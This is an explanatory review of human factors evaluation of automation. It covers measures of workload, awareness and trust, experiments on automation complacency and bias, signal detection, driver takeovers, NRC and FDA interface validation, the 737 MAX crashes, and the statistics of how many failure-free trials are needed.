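Part of the weakness may come from the measurements. The limit on validity in the opening section assumed that the evaluator measures the outcome perfectly. When both measures contain random error, the correlation shrinks further, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

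If the performance score has a reliability of 0.8 and the awareness score 0.5, even a perfect correlation between awareness and performance would be measured as about 0.63, the square root of 0.8 × 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.26 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.41 (0.26 divided by 0.63).

That correction would support Endsley's position, but it needs a trustworthy figure for SAGAT's reliability. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found inconsistent evidence, including a study of nursing students with Cronbach's alpha values from 0.37 to 0.72. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* lists two others, at 0.64 and 0.76, and rates the evidence behind both as very low quality. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely answers to different questions correlate, which isn't quite what the formula requires. A pilot may know the altitude but have lost track of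 the fuel, which would lower alpha even if her score were the same on every test. Testing the same people repeatedly would give a better estimate.

Averaging over more questions and trials would make the scores more reliable. By a standard formula, doubling the number of comparable questions raises a reliability of 0.5 to about 0.67. De Winter and colleagues suspect that averaging explains why a driving study with at least 84 trials per person found a respectable correlation of 0.44. But an evaluator who has to judge an operator or a display today has only the noisy score. She can correct the correlation for noise and learn that awareness may matter more than it seems to, but the correction doesn't make that score more accurate.

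### Eyes, heart and brain

Physiological measures could provide a continuous record without freezes or questions. The most common is eye tracking, in which a camera records where the operator looks. De Winter and colleagues had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and the participants wrote down the state of the dials, as in SAGAT. The eye-based score was how often a participant looked at a dial while its pointer was crossing the threshold. People with higher scores tended to detect more of the crossings, with a correlation of 0.78. Their answers during the freezes were only weakly related to performance.

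This is weaker evidence for eye tracking than it seems. Someone who doesn't look at a dial will hardly notice its pointer crossing a line, so the score already includes much of what it is supposed to predict. De Winter and colleagues raise the same objection to a study in which SAGAT questions about what would happen next predicted scores on a hazard anticipation test. In a harder task, people can look at something without understanding it. A radiologist can look straight at a bleed and mistake it for something harmless, and the eye tracker would still record that she had looked.

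Studies of physiological measures of situation awareness have had mixed results. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that ten of the studies reviewed in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation. Heart rate rose with SAGAT scores in two of three studies, but it also responds to workload. Three studies of electrical activity in the brain all found positive correlations with awareness, which is encouraging but limited evidence. None of the reviews reported a reliability coefficient for any physiological measure. Glasses and changing light also cause problems for eye trackers.

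Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded the brain's electrical activity in 29 people and its blood oxygen in 24 while they carried out a complex task and monitored automation. Monitoring matters most here, because eye movements and pulse can be measured even when a supervisor does nothing visible. But when a signal changes with awareness, workload, stress and lighting, an evaluator can't tell from it alone which of them has changed.

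### Stated trust and actual reliance

Trust questionnaires are the easiest of these measures to administer. The scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 has 12 statements, some about suspicion and possible harm and others about confidence and dependability. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Researchers usually either reverse the scores on the negative statements and average all 12, or score trust and distrust separately. The Trust of Automated Systems Test, a newer scale designed with military testing in mind, has nine statements rated from 1 to 7. Some are about whether the person understands the system and the rest are about whether it performs well, and researchers average each group separately.

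Suppose a radiologist gives the head-scan tool an average trust score of 5.5. A lower workload score is usually better if the results stay the same, but trust can be either too high or too low. Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, note that too much trust can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, while too little leaves a useful system unused. Whether 5.5 is too high depends on how often the tool is right, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

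A trust questionnaire doesn't show what a radiologist will do with an AI tool. One with forty scans waiting may doubt the tool but approve its results because she has no time to check, while a colleague who trusts it completely may open every image because the hospital's rules require it. A radiologist may also have good reason to rely on the tool for large bleeds and check it on small ones. Appropriate reliance consists mostly of making such distinctions, but researchers usually give the questionnaire only once, at the end of a session, and an average over the session hides them.

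Measures of trust in AI remain less well validated than measures of workload and awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) described workload and awareness measures as extensively studied and validated. It found a growing number of competing trust scales, whose reliability and validity researchers had yet to determine, and called for the field to agree on a common set. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) mention heart-rate variability and brain activity as other ways to measure trust, but these would face the same difficulty as physiological measures of awareness. They also note that most of the 76 studies in an earlier review of human-autonomy teams took place in laboratories. Fragiadakis and colleagues offer a framework that combines trust with other measures of the interaction, but nobody had applied it in practice when they published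 it.

A more promising approach, which the National Academies also lists, is to ask people to predict what the AI will do in a given situation, then run the system and check their predictions. If a radiologist correctly predicts that the tool will miss small bleeds near the skull, the evaluator learns that the radiologist understands this specific weakness, which can't be inferred from a rating of 5.5.

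### Good for comparing, poor for certifying

The best defence of these instruments is that designers mostly use them to choose between alternatives. If the same operators doing the same tasks report less workload and answer more SAGAT questions correctly with display B than with display A, B is probably the better display. Much of the error in the scores matters less in such a comparison, because a person who always rates workload high does so for both displays. Designers can also use the answers to individual questions to find faults. If most operators know the altitude but few know which mode the autopilot is in, the mode indicator needs work. Performance measures alone might not reveal this problem until a flight in which the mode mattered.

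Declaring a system safe requires a threshold, which workload and awareness scores do not yet provide. Hart looked for a workload "redline", a level above which workload is too high, and concluded that researchers were a long way from finding one that would hold across tasks. Raters fit the scale to what they have experienced in the experiment, so a score of 60 may describe very different workloads in different laboratories. Awareness scores are similarly hard to interpret, because an operator who answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly may have missed only trivial details, or the one warning that mattered. Most awareness studies also take place in simulators, and one of the reviews covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* found that only 12 per cent of its studies took place in real settings.

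Even a reliable threshold would apply to the operator's state of mind, while safety depends on what the operator does when the machine goes wrong. Bakdash concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. An evaluator can test the operator's response more directly by planting faults. In an FAA study of air traffic control instructors, researchers asked the instructors about their awareness, but also built errors into the simulated traffic and recorded whether the instructors detected them.

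## Do supervisors notice when the machine fails?

Experiments with planted faults show that supervisors often miss a machine's failures, especially when the machine behaves consistently and the supervisors have other work to do. Bainbridge gave reasons to expect this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before most of those experiments were run.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, watch the automation, and take over when it fails.

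Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves the process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An operator who has monitored an automated plant for years may be inexperienced again. She also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong when she takes over.

Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would not have. An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find out, but someone who has to take over within seconds doesn't have time to do that.

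Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Operators therefore need alarms to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An evaluator might therefore find every reading in the log and still not know whether the operator had been paying attention.

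Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company considered inadequate for making them. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. An autopilot might hold the wings level while fuel leaks from one side, then hand over an aircraft that is badly out of balance.

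The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice in a simulator, although nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

Her paper makes an argument and reports no detection rates of its own. Experiments lasting an hour or two can't test its claims about skills that fade over years, but its claims about monitoring are easier to test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend her argument to people who approve the actions of AI agents, also without an experiment.

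### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. The participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The software corrected most of them, and the participants had to catch the rest. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on.

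For half the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 of 16 for some and 9 of 16 for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. After the fourth of twelve blocks, the people with variable automation were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults that the software missed, while the detection rate of those with constant automation stayed low. When the software stopped working entirely in the last two blocks, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

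Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the difference to complacency, meaning that people who work with unchanging automation decide early how well it works and stop questioning it. The two constant groups did not differ significantly, although one had to catch seven faults per block and the other only two. This suggests consistency mattered more than the number of failures, but each group had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

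It is less clear whether the participants were at fault. The experimenters had told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel, and following that instruction meant looking at the gauges less often. Both the constant and variable groups received the instruction, so it can't explain the gap between them, but it may have lowered detection in both. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) also found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whatever the automation's reliability. In an earlier air traffic control simulation, when a computer aid missed conflicts, volunteers noticed them about as well as they noticed the same conflicts without an aid. Complacency in these experiments therefore seems to be largely a problem of divided attention.

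A reliable machine can hide poor supervision, because the team's score depends on both:

share of faults the team catches = r + (1 − r)h

Here r is the share of faults that the machine catches, and h is the share of the remaining faults that the person catches. If the machine catches 99 per cent and the person catches 30 per cent of the rest, the team catches 99.3 per cent. If the person catches 80 per cent of the rest, the team catches 99.8 per cent. If the machine stops working, r falls to zero, and the first team catches 30 per cent of faults while the second catches 80 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the teams' normal results could hardly have told the two supervisors apart.

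### Missed events and wrong advice

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error people make with automated aids. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not alert her to it. In a commission error, she follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka had 80 students fly eight short simulated flights. They tracked a target and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on six.

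The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65 per cent), although the instruments contradicted them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a warning about modern cockpits.

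Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for the unaided students. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. They would have been better off without the aid if a mistake on one of those 12 events did about twice as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88.

On average, students who used the aid underestimated it, estimating that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate tended to make more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Those who thought it gave wrong advice more often tended to make fewer errors. An evaluator who looked only at the average estimate would have concluded that the students were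 too sceptical to rely on the aid too much. The students reported these beliefs afterwards, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

Adding a second person did not improve detection when Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The two groups together missed about 31 per cent of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the study did not test a second person who only had to watch. It still shows that an evaluator can't assume that two reviewers' errors are independent.

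Adding the word "verify" to each recommendation did not help either. Explaining omission and commission errors to the students beforehand reduced the average number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on how many events they missed. It may be easier to teach people to check a recommendation in front of them than to look for a problem that nobody has mentioned.

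Professionals make the same errors. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots used to computerised cockpits. One planted event was a false engine-fire message, which the pilots could have checked against five other indicators, according to Aviation Today. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. A supervisor interviewed after a failure may therefore report checking more evidence than she did.

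The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts are susceptible to both problems, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's result with the explained errors, where training reduced commission errors but did not eliminate them.

### Better in routine, worse in failure

A designer might reasonably accept some missed failures if failures are rare and automation helps the rest of the time. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) examined this trade-off in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* by pooling 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more of the work within a stage of the task or takes over a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it,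 choosing an action and carrying it out.

Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but they worsened situation awareness and performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. A hospital might therefore expect its doctors to handle a failure worse with a tool that recommends a treatment than with one that highlights part of a scan. If the hospital compared the tools only when both were working, it would probably prefer the one that recommends treatments, even though that tool leaves doctors less prepared for a failure.

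Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. In a reply to the engineer David Kaber, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather build principles from observations of complex work than deduce performance from general rules. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the average loss from 18 experiments to a particular control room. It is also a reason to test how that room's operators cope with failures, because good routine performance would not show this.

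### Why the first failure is different

The first failure an operator encounters is usually the hardest to notice. She has no experience of this machine failing, may not know what a failure looks like, and has learned from every previous check that checking was unnecessary. After the first failure, she watches more closely and knows what to look for. Researchers call this the first-failure effect.

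Suppose an evaluator shows 20 operators ten machine failures each. Eight operators notice the first failure, and 18 notice each of the other nine. The average detection rate is 85 per cent, but only 40 per cent for the first failure. If the real machine fails once in several years, the first-failure rate is the better guide to whether operators will notice. Adding more failures to the test would bring the average closer to 90 per cent without making operators better prepared for the first.

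The experiments above probably overestimate how often supervisors notice failures, because the participants knew that the automation was imperfect. In the gauge experiment, everyone encountered at least two failures in the first ten minutes. Professional operators know their systems far better than students do, which might help them, but they may also have seen the automation work correctly thousands of times.

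First failures are expensive to study because each operator can have only one. Waiting a few minutes doesn't restore the operator's original expectations, and telling her beforehand that the session will contain a failure partly defeats the purpose. To get 100 observations, the evaluator needs 100 operators, each of whom must first work with a properly functioning machine long enough to get used to it.

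### Failing to see a fault and hesitating to object

A reviewer who misses a fault may not have recognised it, or may have suspected it but not strongly enough to object. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations using her hit rate (the share of faulty cases she objects to) and her false-alarm rate (the share of sound cases she objects to).

The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Sound cases produce a bell curve of suspicion, and faulty cases produce another of the same width, further to the right. She objects whenever her suspicion exceeds a cut-off, known as the response criterion. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity:

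d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A reviewer with 80 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A reviewer who objected at random would have a d′ of 0, because her hit and false-alarm rates would be the same.

Now suppose faults are rare and most of her objections turn out to be mistaken. She becomes more reluctant to object, and her false alarms fall to 2 per cent. If she can still tell good cases from bad ones as well as before, d′ remains about 2.1 and her hit rate falls to about 53 per cent, so she lets through nearly half of the faults instead of a fifth.

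Her reluctance may be rational. In 1,000 cases with ten faults, she catches eight faults with her original cut-off but raises 99 false alarms. The table compares this with the stricter cut-off and the one that gives the fewest total errors.

| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught out of 10 | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 99 | 101 |
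| Stricter | 53% | 2% | 5.3 | 20 | 25 |
| Fewest total errors | 14% | 0.06% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 9 |

If she never objected, she would make ten errors, so an organisation that counted every error equally would give her almost no reason to review. A miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, which justifies a lower cut-off for objecting, but she will use it only if the organisation accepts the extra false alarms.

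Evaluators who plant faults therefore need to consider how many to plant. If half the test cases are faulty, the reviewer soon learns to object readily, and her hit rate will be higher than it would be at work. The evaluators can still use the test to estimate d′, but they have to find out separately which cut-off she uses when faults are rare.

But a change in the cut-off can't explain everything. A reviewer who doesn't look at a gauge can't detect its fault at any cut-off, so her sensitivity falls. An evaluator has to count false alarms as well as hits to tell inattention from reluctance to report a fault. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues compared detection rates and response times but not false alarms, so it can't show how much of the constant group's poor detection came from inattention and how much from reluctance.

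### Drivers who have to take over

Drivers now face this problem on ordinary roads. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Partial automation also steers, but the driver still has to watch the road. With more advanced systems, the driver may look away until the car signals her to take over.

In a typical takeover study, a simulated car drives itself while the driver reads or plays a game. Then an alarm sounds, perhaps because a stopped vehicle blocks the lane seven seconds ahead. Researchers measure how long the driver takes to look up, grasp the wheel and brake or steer, and often how hard she brakes and how close she comes to a collision. Drivers in these studies take around three seconds on average to respond, but this varies widely with how much time they have and what they were doing beforehand. An early response isn't always a good one, because a driver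 can grab the wheel before she understands the traffic around her.

These studies measure what happens after the alarm. A safe takeover depends on two chances multiplied together:

chance of a safe takeover = chance of noticing in time × chance of responding well after noticing

A loud alarm raises the chance that a driver notices the problem to nearly 100 per cent, so the study mostly measures the chance that the driver then responds well. Suppose 95 per cent of drivers respond well once they notice a problem. With an alarm, about 95 per cent take over safely. If the car drifts out of its lane without an alarm and only 40 per cent notice in time, 38 per cent take over safely. Training that made every driver respond perfectly would raise this only to 40 per cent.

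Average response times can also hide missed failures. A driver who never notices a failure has no response time, so if researchers average only the drivers who responded, the result could look good even when most drivers missed a silent failure.

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was a failure of this kind. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at a phone, and no alarm sounded in time for her to take over. If an alarm had sounded at 5.6 seconds, a driver who responded in three seconds would have had 2.6 seconds left to brake. Judging by takeover times, the driver could have coped, but those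 times assume that the car detects its own failure and raises an alarm.

Studies of drivers' attention are more relevant, but their results vary. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, reports that drivers using either technology are less aware of the situation than manual drivers when they do other things, but can be more aware when they have a reason to look for objects around them. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies of partial automation found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, while others did not.

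Looking at the road doesn't ensure that a driver will notice hazards. In a simulated 40-minute drive in a partially automated car, participants told to watch for hazards detected fewer as the drive went on, and they reported high workload and stress. A camera that monitors the driver's eyes can detect someone looking at a phone, but like other eye trackers, it can't tell whether someone looking at the road is noticing the hazards there.

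Alarms also don't guarantee that a person will understand the failure, particularly when several go off at once, as they did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But a test with an alarm at least resembles a failure that the machine can detect. To learn how drivers respond to failures it can't detect, an evaluator would have to let the car drift towards the edge of its lane without an alarm, late in a long, uneventful drive, and only once for each driver.

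## How do regulators test an interface, and how many trials are enough?

Regulators must decide whether people can operate a machine safely before anyone relies on it, when usually only a few people have tried it. The US regulators of nuclear plants and medical devices have written detailed methods for testing the interface. Aircraft certification also depends on assumptions about how pilots respond to failures, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed that some of those assumptions were wrong.

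### Three Mile Island

Much of the nuclear practice goes back to the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, appeared high. The operators had learned not to let this tank fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

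The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, criticised the control room as well as the operators' training. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The valve light worked as designed, but it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The light would have passed a test that checked only whether operators could see and read it.

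In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes. The same company had supplied both reactors, and one of its engineers urged it to warn other plants, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

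HFES, the American professional society for human factors specialists, says the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has played a vital role since the Three Mile Island (TMI) accident in making sure that designers of nuclear plants consider human factors. Under one of the resulting rules, headed "Additional TMI-related requirements", the NRC expects control rooms to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles.

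### Licensed crews in a full simulator

NRC staff review a new control room using the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). Its third revision dates from 2012, and *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) still refers to it for the review procedures. The applicant, usually the company that wants to build or modify a plant, first checks that the interface provides every alarm, display and control the operators need, and that each follows design guidelines. Then it tests whether crews can run the plant with the interface. The NRC calls this last step integrated system validation.

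The simulator must closely reproduce the control room, including the noise, the delays in the data and even displays that a scenario doesn't require, because neighbouring controls can affect how operators find the right one. The participants are licensed operators, not engineers or instructors. The applicant may not select crews for their known good performance, or use anyone who belongs to the design organisation or took part in earlier evaluations. Crews train until their performance stops improving, but they don't rehearse the test scenarios.

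The scenarios cover normal operation, accidents, and failures of the instruments and displays. In some, the operators have no detailed procedure to follow. The NRC gives the example of a ruptured tube in a steam generator when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have also failed. The operators have to infer the rupture from slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Other scenarios begin with a long quiet period and then suddenly present the crew with many signals at once, or lead operators into errors to see whether they can recover. The applicant must not fill the test with textbook accidents or with scenarios it expects the crews to handle well.

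For each scenario, the applicant decides in advance what to measure and which measures the design has to pass. A pass criterion might be that the crew restores cooling within a time calculated by engineers. Without such a calculation, the applicant can compare the design with one or more existing systems or use a standard set by experts. The applicant can also record workload and situation awareness, either as pass criteria or only to help explain the crews' performance. If a crew fails a pass criterion, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted, and normally repeats the kind of test that exposed it.

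This procedure addresses several weaknesses of the studies in earlier sections. The participants are professionals, the people running the validation have never been part of the design team, and the failures include faults in the display. The NRC acknowledges that the procedure also has limits. Crews know somebody is observing them and may try harder than usual. A simulated plant has no production targets, so a crew loses nothing by shutting it down, whereas a crew at a real plant might hesitate.

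The NRC sets no minimum number of crews. It expects the applicant to document the "statistical and logical bases" for concluding that performance will be acceptable, and to leave a margin of error because crews may vary more in real operation than they did in the test.

### Fifteen users per group

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), a manufacturer should normally test at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. A test of an infusion pump for both nurses and patients at home would therefore need at least 30 participants.

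The participants perform every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if a user did it wrongly or not at all. They use the final version of the device, with its real labels and instructions. If real users would receive training, the participants receive the same training and then wait before the test, sometimes for an hour and sometimes for days, to allow for forgetting. They work without help and without thinking aloud. Observers record errors and close calls, in which a user corrects a mistake before it does harm. Afterwards, an interviewer asks the participants what happened.

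The interviews can reveal more than the error count. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. Two others make no error but say that the same screen confused them. The manufacturer learns that the screen misled five people, redesigns it and tests it again. It can't promise more training or a clearer manual instead without showing that this would work.

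The FDA supports its minimum with an experiment by Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Faulkner then drew smaller samples of several sizes from the 60, 100 of each size, and counted how many of the known problems each sample had found. Samples of five people found 86 per cent on average, but the worst found only 55 per cent. Samples of 15 found 97 per cent on average, and all of them found at least 90 per cent. Going from 15 people to 30 added about two percentage points to the average.

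These percentages are shares of the problems that at least one of the 60 people encountered, and they come from one piece of software. The FDA concedes that the correct sample size for a particular device is hard to calculate, because problems differ in how often they occur and users differ in how likely they are to encounter them. It presents 15 participants as a practical minimum and expects more for some devices.

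The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026 but did not fundamentally change its expectations for validation testing, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). Separate guidance, issued in May 2026, covers which results a manufacturer should send to the FDA. In the FDA's briefing on it, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials discussed software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer changes how well the algorithm detects lesions but not the interface, the users or the labelling, it need only submit a conclusion and a short summary of its human factors work.

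That makes sense if the question is whether doctors can still read the screen and press the right button. But their task may have changed. Suppose the old version often missed flat lesions, and doctors had learned to look for those themselves. If the new version finds flat lesions but misses more small ones, the screen will look the same, but doctors will keep looking for flat lesions out of habit when they should be looking for small ones. The FDA officials stressed that these categories determine only what a manufacturer submits, not how carefully it has to test. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, also advises companies to be ready to share study results they think they needn't submit, because in her experience FDA reviewers expect to see them.

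### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS, which relied on this sensor alone, repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, correct the stabiliser with the switches on the column and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure to cut power to the stabiliser motor. These assumptions were in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft.

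The assumptions also affected how much protection the engineers had to build in. Boeing classified unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It could justify that class only if pilots responded quickly and correctly. If it had chosen "catastrophic", the rules would have required a design in which no single failure could cause the event, so the system could not have depended on one sensor.

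Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that the tests had not simulated the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS. In the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find the most urgent problem among these signals, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They also had little chance of recognising MCAS by name, since Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

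There had been evidence of slow responses before the aircraft entered service. According to a 2020 report by the US House committee on transportation, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a condition within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

Three airline crews encountered the fault in service. On the flight before the Indonesian crash, one crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The other two crews lost control. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses, and have manufacturers consider all the alerts that a failure could produce. More trials of Boeing's original test would not have corrected the error, because every trial would have left out the same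 alerts.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a test does present the whole failure, and 15 people face it once each and all notice it. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁵. A miss rate of 18 per cent would still give a clean result about 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore call 18 per cent the upper 95 per cent bound: a higher miss rate would produce a clean result less than once in twenty such tests. For n trials without a miss, the formula is:

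upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger tests, this is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials, no misses | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show that operators miss fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, an evaluator therefore needs about 2,995 trials without a miss. A single miss would make the target harder to reach. In a test of 15 trials, one miss instead of none raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 18 to about 28 per cent.

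By the same arithmetic, if a confusing screen causes one user in five to make an error, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it. For a fault that affects one user in ten, the chance is 79 per cent, and for one in a hundred, only 14 per cent. A test of this size is good at finding common faults, but it will probably miss a rare one, even one that could kill a patient.

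### Why one person can't do all the trials

Trials on the same operator are not independent, since a person who overlooks an alarm once is more likely than others to overlook it in later trials. Testing one operator 2,995 times is therefore not equivalent to testing 2,995 operators once each, though it would be much cheaper.

Suppose one nurse in five always overlooks a certain alarm and the other four never do. If a manufacturer tests one randomly chosen nurse 100 times, there is an 80 per cent chance that she will catch every alarm. The formula would then give an upper bound of 3 per cent on the miss rate, although nurses as a group miss 20 per cent of these alarms. Testing 15 randomly chosen nurses once each would give a 96.5 per cent chance of including at least one who overlooks the alarm.

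Most cases are less extreme. A common rule of thumb estimates how many independent trials a set of repeated trials is worth:

effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per person, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than results from different people) to 1 (identical). If 15 people do 20 trials each and ρ is 0.3, the 300 trials give about as much information as 45 independent ones. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be roughly 6.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

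Repetition also makes participants more alert because of the first-failure effect. The FDA applies similar reasoning to automated external defibrillators, which bystanders use to restart a heart. It wants only one test session per participant because a bystander in a real emergency doesn't get to practice.

In a control room, the independent unit is the crew rather than the operator, because people who share displays and talk to each other can all accept the same wrong diagnosis, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. Testing ten crews of five on a scenario therefore provides ten independent trials rather than fifty.

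### Failures too rare to test for

Some safety targets are so strict that no feasible number of trials could confirm them. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, makes this argument about software. For the most critical aircraft systems, the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure. With a thousand copies running at once, the test would take about 340 years.

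They also calculated what a failure-free record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate:

chance of surviving another t hours = T / (T + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance that it will survive another 10,000 is about 9 per cent. A good record thus supports confidence over a future period about as long as the record, or shorter. More confidence requires other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined several kinds, including good development practice, experience with similar systems and redundant programs written by separate teams, and concluded that none could close so large a gap.

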